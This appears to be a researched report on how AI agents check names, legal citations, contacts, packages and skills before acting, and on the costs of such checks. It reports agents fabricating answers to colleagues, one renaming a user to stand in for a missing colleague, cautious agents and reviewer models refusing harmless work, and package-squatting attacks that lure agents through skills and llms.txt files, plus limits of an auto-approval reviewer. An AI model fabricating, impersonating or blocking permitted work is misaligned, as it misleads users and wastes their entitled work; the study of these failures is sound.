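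Correcting a filing doesn't always fix it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attached quotations that don't appear in them. His correction deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them.

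Professional rules give lawyers some discretion over how much to check, but not for court filings. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that the amount of review should depend on the AI tool and the task, which resembles the cost-based view. But it said lawyers must review any output submitted to a court, including the citations, and correct any errors. Some courts have since added this check to their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

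An agent can do much of this checking, but the lawyer remains responsible for it. The agent should keep a link to each decision it found and the passage it relied on, so the lawyer can confirm both without repeating the search.

### The lookups a citation needs

A citation can fail in several ways, and each needs a different check. The table adapts a list that Hicks wrote for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

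| Question | How to answer it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Search a database of decisions for the citation | The case may not support the point |
| Does it say what the brief claims? | Read the decision, and search its text for any quotation | A later court may have overturned it |
| Is it still good law? | Consult a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case | The argument may still hurt the client |

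Free Law Project runs a free service that lets a program check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. It also has a connector that lets AI assistants search the database directly. The public search page looks up only the first citation it finds in the text a user pastes in, so the others may be fake even if that one is real.

The program also has to compare the case's name with its number. *State v. Smith* appears at 322 Neb. 892, which means volume 322, page 892 of Nebraska's official reports. If a brief cited an invented "Jones v. Lee, 322 Neb. 892", a search for the number alone would find a real decision and the check would pass. A database can also lack a genuine decision, so an agent that gets "not found" should try another source before it tells the user that the case is fake.

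To check the notice statute in the letter to Dana, the agent first has to find out which state's law governs the contract, since two states can use the same section number for different subjects. It can then read the section in that state's current official code. Asking the user whether the statute exists would help little, because the user may have misremembered it.

Specialist legal research tools rely less on memory because they retrieve documents before they answer, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination Free?*, which found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading tools. Those figures include answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support, so they don't measure how often the tools invent cases. This broader definition is closer to what a lawyer needs to know. The tools have probably improved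 since the study.

Fabricated citations are still the error courts catch most often, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), a review of Charlotin's database up to December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also common. But it is easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that it was misread, so the database probably understates the subtler errors. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, an error that checking whether the case exists would not catch.

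### Two people with the same name

Suresh Babu and Indukuri, who described the request to "email Alex about the launch", also measured how often agents choose the wrong target. They gave five models 60 office tasks involving emails, meetings, documents, customer records and support tickets. The agents always picked the right tool. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of runs.

| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Did not act |
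|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Act after retrieving candidates | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Act only if one candidate is clearly best | 31.7 | 0 | 68.3 |

The last method applies the same kind of test as Althoubi's Robust-Apply, and the agent asks the user or holds back when no candidate passes. This prevented every wrong action, but the agent did not act in 68.3% of runs. Only about 8% of them were ambiguous, meaning nothing in the request or the data identified the target. For every 26 mistakes it prevented, it held back at least 42 actions that an agent acting directly would have got right. That may be worthwhile for sending contracts, but it would not be for opening documents.

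The comparison is also biased toward the cautious method, because the other two had to act and weren't allowed to ask. It doesn't show that looking up candidates is useless, either. The agents that acted directly already had the people and documents in their prompts, so retrieval gave them little new information.

The 26% figure comes from tasks built to be confusing. The direct method chose the wrong target in 20% of runs where two people had similar names, in every run where the right meeting depended on its date or purpose, and in no run where only one target was plausible. *CLASHarness* (2026) supports that last result with requests that clearly named a recipient, such as "Avery_Safety_Officer". For each of nine recipients in eight sample rounds, between 10 and 14 of the 14 models messaged the right person.

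Some mail tools force a lookup by rejecting bare names. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov", received an "Invalid email address" error, and then found both addresses in the contacts. From this run, the system wrote a rule for later tasks that the agent should look up each name first and, if several contacts match, choose by exact name, city or most recent contact. Under the rule, the agent should ask the user only if the choice is still unclear.

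The rule would prevent the error but could cause another that goes unnoticed. If the user wrote to one Dana yesterday about lunch and to another last month about the contract, the most recent contact is the wrong choice for an email about the contract. The rule also has the agent check that each address contains an @ sign and a domain, but this doesn't show whose address it is.

British banks faced a similar problem with transfers, which they used to route by account number alone. Under Confirmation of Payee, introduced in 2020, the payer's bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the account and reports a match, a close match or no match before the money moves. A mail tool that requires a matching name and address would work the same way and have the same weakness, since the wrong person's name and address also match each other. Customers can also pay despite a warning,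 so an agent would need a rule to stop and ask when the names don't match.

### Missing colleagues and made-up answers

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tested agents in a simulated software company where another model played their colleagues. In one task, an agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. The paper doesn't identify the model, and this is a single anecdote about older systems.

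A rule that tells an agent to look a name up can fail if the agent can edit the directory it checks. In this story, a search for the colleague would have succeeded after the agent changed the directory. A developer can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access. The harness could also require a "no such person" message to the user when a search finds nobody, so that the agent has an acceptable way to stop.

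In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied agents that found the right colleague but then made up an answer to that colleague's question. They ran agents in several simulated workplaces, saved the prompt just before a risky decision and gave it to other models. In one case, an agent needed the attendee list for a company meeting. Huang Jie, the colleague who had the list, asked which department had organised the meeting. The agent had no way of knowing, but a DeepSeek model replied that it was Engineering. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user instead.

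When a colleague asked something the agent couldn't answer, the eleven models with complete results made up a reply between 32% (GPT-4o) and 50% of the time. The researchers chose these cases because they tended to cause trouble, so the figures don't apply to ordinary conversations. The model that judged the replies also agreed with human reviewers only about 76% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

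These inventions can lead to more wrong names. If Huang Jie believes the reply, the agent will receive a real list of attendees for the wrong meeting. Each person on it exists, so looking up their addresses later won't reveal the mistake.

MIRAGE-Bench also includes a case in which an agent messaged the wrong person despite knowing the right name. The agent had to write to two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it tried to open Mark's conversation, but the click didn't work and Mike's stayed on the screen. The agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike. Reading the name at the top of the conversation just before sending would have prevented the mistake, but an earlier directory search wouldn't have.

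### When to search and when to ask

A search is enough when the request or the available records single out one person. If the contract names Dana Ortiz as its signer and the address book has one Dana Ortiz, the agent can send it without asking. ACCORD's verifier looks for the same kind of evidence when it checks which "John" a user means. But if two Danas worked on the contract, or the user means a third who isn't in the address book, only the user knows which Dana is meant. In CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants described in *TRACE* (2026), the agent should settle an ambiguity itself where it can and ask only when it must.

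Models are poor at judging when they have reached that point. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. The agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated human a question specifically about it. The table covers the database tasks, which the models could attempt three times.

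| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps filled by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. The fall in solved tasks overstates how badly the models ask questions, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass, and one that fills 61% of gaps will still miss at least one in many tasks. The share of gaps filled is a better measure. It shows that the two GPT models rarely asked for what they needed, while Gemini asked more often but wasted almost two-thirds of its questions.

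When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it inspect the database, it filled only 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. Most gaps became visible only when the model looked at the data, just as an agent may not realise that "Dana" is ambiguous until it has searched the contacts. So a lookup can be valuable even when it can't resolve an ambiguity, because it shows the agent that it needs to ask.

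*Gaia2* (2026) comes closer to everyday requests by simulating a phone with contacts, email and a calendar. Some of its tasks are impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, and the agent should do the clear parts and then tell the user about the problem. GPT-5 did so in 51.9% of these tasks with reasoning set to high, but in only 20.6% with it set to minimal. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 27.3% with extended reasoning, and GPT-4o in 4.4%. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, explains that each request had to tell the agent to look for ambiguities and report them. Users seldom add such an instruction, so these models might have done worse with ordinary requests, although newer models may do better.

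Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that filled in missing information, and it got better at both asking questions and solving the tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests the model learned something more general than which facts database tasks tend to leave out.

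Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend that when the agent asks the user a clarifying question, it name the candidates it found and say how they differ. If the agent asks only "Which Dana?", the user has to guess what it has seen. If it asks "Do you mean Dana Ortiz at the supplier or Dana Wu in accounts?", the user can answer in a few seconds and can also notice if the right Dana is missing.

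## Whether existence is the right thing to check

A contact search may return the wrong Dana by accident, but a stranger can deliberately create a package to match a wrong name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and according to Churilov, neither registry reviews first uploads. If models keep inventing the same package name, someone can register it and wait for an agent to install it. An existence lookup will pass once the name is registered.

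Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). An older trick, typosquatting, relies on people mistyping a popular package's name. npm now blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, as Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?*, but this stops few invented names because most aren't misspellings.

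An agent that inspects a slopsquatted package only after installing it may be too late. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked during installation.

In Churilov's study, strangers registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, though the models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware. The evidence that people and agents would install such packages is stronger. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending `huggingface-cli`, a Python package that didn't exist, and uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Durnas, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

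It is hard to prove that attackers choose package names because language models invent them. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 malicious npm packages that appeared between August and October 2025 and had over 86,000 installs. One was `unused-imports`, a plausible short form of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security calls this slopsquatting, while Durnas says that nobody can prove what the attackers intended. A person might shorten the name in the same way. Koi Security and Durnas's employer both sell protection against such attacks.

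### A name that spread before the package existed

On January 14, 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen published an empty npm package called `react-codeshift`. Nobody had published a package with that name before, but 237 repositories on GitHub already contained instructions to run it, as Eriksen recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name blends the names of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

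Eriksen traced it to a single change on October 17, 2025, when a project added 47 agent skills written by a language model. A skill is a set of instructions, usually in a text file, that an agent loads for doing a task. At least two of the 47 told the agent to run `react-codeshift`. Other programmers then copied the project, and about 100 of them kept the file in the same place. One user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese.

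The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day and one to four on each of the next five. Eriksen says that an unused package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads from automatic scanners on the first day and then none, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but there were only 12 later downloads, and some could have come from people following the same instructions.

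An agent that looked up the name on January 13 would have received "not found" and could have stopped. Two days later the same lookup would have succeeded, even though the package did nothing. The agent would also have read the name in a file rather than recalled it from memory, so a harness that accepts any name found in earlier tool output would have accepted this one. That rule is reasonable when the user has supplied a project's full address.

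Official documentation can contain the same mistake. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found package names nobody had claimed in some `llms.txt` files, which companies put on their websites for agents to read. Less than an hour after the researchers registered one of these names, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server.

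### Real packages that nobody meant

An existence lookup can also pass for the wrong package when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that models had suggested on PyPI. All four existed, but none was the package a user would probably want.

| Name | What PyPI has | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last released in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
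| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last released in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `pil` | A long-dormant project | `pillow` |

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for hallucinated package names in the output of small models that run on a developer's own computer. The detector first checks whether PyPI has the package, then uses a classifier to judge whether the package looks genuine. Half of the 179 names it flagged as hallucinated were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have missed that half.

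Some of the 90 flags on existing packages were on correct code. At least 54 were for names like `pil` and `tabula`, which are right in an import statement but wrong in an install command. The detector collected both import names and install names, and it translated an import name to its package name only when PyPI had no package with the import name. An agent makes a real mistake when it sees the error "No module named PIL" and installs `pil`.

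Schipper also checked the 34 package names in a month of his own agents' install commands. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool he had written himself and never published, so the only alarm was false. An early version of his script had also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three were registered. With about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, by Churilov's count, a wrong name has a fair chance of matching a registered package.

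### Agent skills

Models have had less time to learn the names of skills. Anthropic published the standard format in December 2025, and one catalogue, SkillsMP, already lists more than 1.7 million. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked 12 configurations of models and agents to recommend skills in response to 15,000 prompts. They took 5,000 prompts from developer forum questions and wrote the other 10,000 from descriptions of popular skills, so that these had a right answer. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in neither the skill registries nor a GitHub search.

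On average, 36.0% of the distinct names from models used alone were invented, and 36.9% of those from agents. Rates for individual configurations ran from 6.5% to 62.0%. These figures can't serve as *p*, because a real skill that a model recommends a hundred times counts the same as an invented one that it recommends once. The chance that any one recommendation is wrong is probably lower. Many configurations also declined to name a skill most of the time. Claude Code gave no name for 90.9% of the prompts, but 81 of the 234 distinct names it gave were invented.

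Eleven of the 12 configurations could search the web and were instructed to do so if unsure, but this didn't prevent the problem. A search for an invented skill called `text-editor-tool` finds many pages about text editors, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill with that name. Web search had a similar weakness when several GitHub projects shared a name, because each result was real but might not be the intended project.

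Asking a model whether a skill existed worked no better. The models rejected about 91% of the invented names but accepted only 10% of the real ones. The average of those two rates is 51%, barely above the 50% they would have scored by rejecting every name.

Yuan and colleagues then gave four smaller models a list of the ten real skills that best matched each request and told them to choose only from that list. The table shows the results without and with this retrieval step.

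| Model | Distinct names invented | Right skill found |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% → 10.0% | 2.2% → 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% → 0.9% | 16.5% → 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% → 0.6% | 20.7% → 16.0% |

The average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best model with retrieval found the right skill only about one time in six. The two models that had been better at finding it got worse. One likely reason is that the list contained only names, with no descriptions or publishers, so the models had little information to choose by. The test also counted any other skill as wrong, even if it would have done the job. Larger models might choose better, but they would still need to know more about the ten skills than that they exist.

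### Asking the right source

A lookup should query the list that the action will use. For a Python package, that is usually PyPI, and for a skill, it is the registry the agent will install from. A match elsewhere can mislead. In Yuan and colleagues' study, 15% of the invented skill names were real packages on PyPI or npm, so an agent that checked those names against a package registry would have approved them.

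Many organisations install packages from mirrors, which copy PyPI's files and may keep a package after PyPI has removed it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found over 4,500 malicious packages in the major mirrors. An agent that checks PyPI but installs from a mirror may therefore get a file that PyPI no longer offers, and an agent that checks only the mirror may never learn that PyPI has removed the file.

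An agent should look up a company's private packages in the company's own registry. These packages aren't expected to be on PyPI, so a match there is a warning sign. Churilov recounts that in 2021 Alex Birsan showed that a package manager could silently replace an internal package with a public one of the same name. The developer should therefore tell the installer which registry to use for each private package, instead of letting it try them all.

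TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* compared coding tools on the ten web-development tasks that had produced the most invented names. A setup that checked names against live registries did best, but some still got through, including names borrowed from JavaScript for use in Python.

Even the right registry can require little for a listing. SkillsMP automatically collects skills from public GitHub repositories, so a listing there shows little more than that someone has put a file on GitHub.

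### Publisher, age and purpose

When a package with the given name exists, the agent can compare its details with what the user wanted. For the CSV merge package, it could read the description on PyPI, see who published it and when, and follow the link to its source code. Reading the description would be enough to rule out `tabula` for anyone who wanted to extract tables from a PDF. But an attacker can copy a description, so checking it mainly catches accidental mix-ups.

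Raj and Sahu's classifier got 82% of its signal from two details, the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub. A handwritten rule using only these two did as well as the full classifier. But the test sets contained only two to 12 invented names per model. A publisher can also add a GitHub link to any package, so the link is stronger evidence if the linked project also lists that package as its own.

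Eriksen and Durnas both recommend checking the publisher. This works best when the agent knows whom to expect, for example, because the user named the company or an official site links to the account. But publishers can be imitated too. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes this problem on a skill registry, where a scope is the prefix meant to show who owns a skill.

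Some registries offer stronger evidence of where a package came from. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts a release from an automated build in a specified code repository, so the maintainer doesn't need a password that someone could steal. Trusted publishing shows that a package came from a particular project, but the agent still has to know whether that is the right project. It can also fail. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw affecting packages with 10 million downloads.

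Age and popularity are weaker evidence. A package registered last week deserves suspicion, but an old one may also be dangerous. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole login credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. PyPI also lets new owners take over abandoned projects, so a package's early history may not be evidence about its current owner. Download counts can also mislead, since Lanyado's package had 30,000 downloads even though it was empty.

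### Pinned versions and approved lists

A check is wasted if the package changes before the agent installs it, the same race between check and use that affects files. Developers can prevent this by pinning the package, which means recording its exact version and a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered. The installer rejects any download that doesn't match.

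The pin has to cover everything the installation downloads. Anyone who inspected one of the PhantomRaven packages on npm saw a harmless program that printed "Hello, world!" and appeared to need no other packages. During installation, npm fetched the harmful part from the attacker's server, which could send something different each time. A developer can block packages that download code from outside the registry. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also recommends turning off install scripts, the commands a package runs during installation, where possible.

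A name can still exist but refer to something different. For example, some projects identify a release by a label that its owner can later attach to different code. After attackers compromised three widely used tools in less than two weeks in March 2026, *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) was updated with advice to pin such releases to the identifier of one exact revision, which always refers to the same code.

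Pinning preserves whatever the developer chose, so if an agent pins `tabula` by mistake, every later installation will fetch the wrong package. An approved list controls the choice itself, because the harness allows only packages that someone has reviewed, and anything else needs a person's permission. Linux distributions such as Debian have long worked similarly. As *package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains, a maintainer there reviews new software before users can install it with the standard command.

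An approved list can be manageable even for a large organisation. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a multinational software company that used 1,596 Python packages, a tiny fraction of PyPI. Little direct evidence shows how well approved lists work for agents. The closest is the retrieval test with skills, which suggests that a list would stop most invented names but wouldn't ensure that the agent picks the right entry.

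### Waiting before installing something new

Many package managers can block releases younger than a set age, which gives researchers and scanners time to find malware. In September 2025, for example, an attacker took over an npm maintainer's account and published harmful versions of packages with over two billion downloads a week. The harmful versions were online for about two hours, according to GitHub.

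The evidence for short waits comes mostly from attacks like that one. *package managers need to cool down* cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub concluded from 21 incidents that a wait could have blocked most of them, and its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. Tassio (2026) compared detection times for npm malware and recommends waiting eight days.

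Those figures are less relevant to slopsquatting. When an attacker hijacks a popular package, people install the bad version immediately and someone soon notices. A package under an invented name may sit unnoticed for months before a model suggests it, and by then a one-week waiting period won't block it. In October, Koi Security found 80 packages still online from the PhantomRaven campaign, which had begun in August. A harness could reasonably require a much longer history for a package the project has never used than for an update to one it already uses.

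The wait also has to apply to the command the agent runs. Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, so an agent that runs `npm install` bypasses the delay. The developer needs to set the delay in the package manager. npm, pnpm, Yarn, pip and uv all support one, and pnpm has waited a day by default since version 11, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

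Few projects used Dependabot's update delay in its first months. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned it on by the end of April 2026, when it was still optional. Most set it to seven days. Some critics doubt that waiting works and point out that it delays security fixes (for example, *on dependency cooldowns*, 2025). Dependabot exempts security updates for that reason.

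### What registries can do

A registry can protect every agent by not letting anyone register names that agents often invent, so that trying to install one fails. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm puts a placeholder on some names after removing malware from them. An organisation can also own an npm scope, such as `@ember`, and nobody else can publish under it.

Registry rules and name reservation leave gaps. When Churilov sent PyPI an early list of Python names that all five models he tested had invented, PyPI's existing rules left 41 of them open to registration. Reservation works best for names that many models share, but 92.8% of the invented skill names in Yuan and colleagues' study each came from only one configuration. They conclude that reserving names can't replace an exact lookup, and that an agent should refuse to recommend any skill it can't trace to a published file.

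Registries can also scan what people upload. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It averaged 2.48 malicious packages and about two false alarms a day, few enough for PyPI's staff to review by hand. The count doesn't show how many malicious packages it missed, so an agent still can't treat a package as safe because PyPI has left it online.

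## What checking costs in time, money and refused work

Before installing one new package, a careful agent could query PyPI, read the description, check the publisher, follow the link to the source code and ask the user. Each step can catch a mistake that the others miss, but each takes time and money, and asking also interrupts the user.

### The lookup and what it leaves behind

The time a local check takes depends mostly on whether the harness or the model starts it. The harness can check a shell command in about 2.55 milliseconds, although Althoubi found that reading a program's help text for the first time could take nearly three seconds. If the model has to request the check, it must also write a tool call and read the result, which usually takes longer than the check itself.

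Web searches cost more. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) priced one search the same as 500 tokens written by the model, based on typical market prices. They priced each token the model reads at a quarter of a token it writes. At those prices, a search that returns 2,000 tokens costs as much as writing 1,000.

That counts reading the results only once. If the agent searches at step 5 of a 50-step task, the harness sends the same 2,000 tokens at each of the remaining 45 steps, or 90,000 tokens in total. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the cost rises more slowly than the token count. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) estimate in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* that the output of local tools accounts for 4% to 12% of the cost of a coding run.

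Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open models on 24 coding tasks. A separate model then read the reasoning from 2,801 runs and rated how often the agent rechecked something it had already settled.

| Redundant checking | Runs | Median cost | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.0× | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.5× | 8 |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.4× | 9 |
| Level 3 or higher | 213 | 18.3× | 15 |

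Success rates were about the same at every level. But the repeated checks probably didn't cause the whole 18-fold increase, because those runs made only 2.5 times as many tool calls. One of the study's two harnesses also cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as the other and ran tests far more often, so it may account for many of the expensive runs.

The experiment on prompt wording is better evidence. When Weinberger and Hozez told agents to be unusually certain of their work, the agents typically made 1.75 more tool calls after they had already succeeded and took about four seconds longer, but they solved no more tasks. One agent reran a passing set of tests six times.

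Telling an agent to stop early can also make it fail. On a task with an ambiguous description, an agent given that instruction failed in three of five runs because it hadn't read the file that listed the requirements. It failed in none of the runs without the instruction.

A second model that checks every step costs far more than a local check. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent proposed three actions at each step and a verifier scored them. The agent solved 76.2% of tasks, up from 75.5%, and needed fewer steps (38.2 instead of 46.4), but the total cost was 2.16 times as high. With five proposals per step, it solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. ACCORD's costs rose by a similar factor, but it checked only writes and gained much more on its own benchmark.

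### Unnecessary tool calls

Models often use tools for questions they could answer alone. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) measures this with an overuse rate, the share of all questions on which a model uses a tool but could have answered without one. If a model can answer 80% of questions alone and uses a tool on half of those, its overuse rate is 40%. On school mathematics problems, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B, both small models from before 2025.

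Tools also lowered some scores. GPT-4o-mini solved 73% of a harder set of mathematics problems by reasoning alone and 54.5% when it could use tools. But on questions that included recent facts, tools raised its accuracy from 44% to 56%.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of school problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools, and a problem counted as easy for that model if the model solved it at least four times. The researchers then let the model use tools. The table shows accuracy without and with tools.

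| Model | Easy problems | Calls per easy problem | Hard problems | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% → 20.1% | 1.26 |

Gemini called tools almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, and Haiku called them more often on easy ones. The changes in accuracy are less reliable because Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems using the same runs that gave the scores without tools, so problems a model got right by luck ended up in the easy group. Even without tools, scores on a second attempt would probably have fallen for the easy group and risen for the hard group.

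An available tool can also make a model less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 500 questions with and without access to a related tool they didn't need. Their accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. This is a reason to have the harness run routine checks, so the model doesn't need a tool for them.

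Prompts are a crude way to reduce unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to use tools less also cut calls they needed on hard tasks. The same model can both make unnecessary calls and skip necessary ones. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of arithmetic questions. On a test of common misconceptions, it made an unnecessary call on 13.2% of questions and skipped a necessary one on 17.9%.

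All these studies count a lookup as unnecessary if the model would have been right without it, which an agent can't know in advance. If an agent gets 96% of names right, 96% of its lookups are unnecessary by this definition. Looking up every name can still be worthwhile if a mistake wastes more than 25 times as much time or money as a lookup. Also, a model can do simple arithmetic without help, but it can't work out a fact such as Dana's address.

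### Searches that bring in misleading text

Xie and colleagues tested what happens when models search for answers to questions that searching can't settle. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. For these, the model should point out the problem or ask for clarification. Each model answered with and without access to Wikipedia, which it could search up to ten times per question.

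| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

Recognition fell from 27.7% to 22.0% on questions with missing or ambiguous details, like the one about Georgia. These questions are the closest to a request that could refer to either of two Danas.

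Much of the problem seems to come from the retrieved text. The models recognised only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every document appeared to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when every document suggested that there was no answer. Documents suggesting no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned, probably because people seldom write pages about things that don't exist.

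OpenAI's o4-mini gained most of its accuracy from the first search and stopped improving after about seven, but it kept getting worse at recognising unanswerable questions as it searched more. Across six models, adding examples of when to decline raised recognition of unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 1.8 points.

Training can teach a model to search less. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for correct answers, but reduced the reward when it searched more than it needed to. They first trained it on examples with a random number of searches, because otherwise it tended to end up always or never searching.

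On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a model trained without the penalty made 3.0 searches per question and got 56.3% right. With the penalty, it made 1.14 searches and got 55.4% right. On single-fact questions, the model still searched every time under a mild penalty. A stricter penalty cut the average to 0.64 searches, with accuracy about one point lower than without a penalty. This fits the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which always retrieving earned a low reward.

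Gul and colleagues then removed the search tool and treated any attempt to search as a sign that the model didn't know the answer. This worked about as well as training a model specifically to decline. A harness could use the same signal to spot doubtful names, but it would have to weigh the stakes separately, because the penalty didn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### False alarms from a second model

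Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. When a slower check reviewed everything the first had blocked, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%.

The second stage also let more bad actions through. Of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the fast check missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

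When the reviewer blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually has to retry once, because it learns the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, which might contain text planted by an attacker. It can't tell whether the agent found a job's ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic wants it to block an agent that was told "cancel my job" and chose the job with the most similar name. If that was the right job, the block is a false alarm that the reviewer couldn't have recognized from what it sees.

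OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of the actions sent to it in a sample of internal work. The reviewer therefore wrongly refused at most 0.9% of those actions, and probably fewer, because some refusals must have been right.

A check can also reduce an agent's usefulness without blocking anything. When Yuan and colleagues made four models choose from a list of real skills, two became worse at finding the right one.

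### How carefully people read approval prompts

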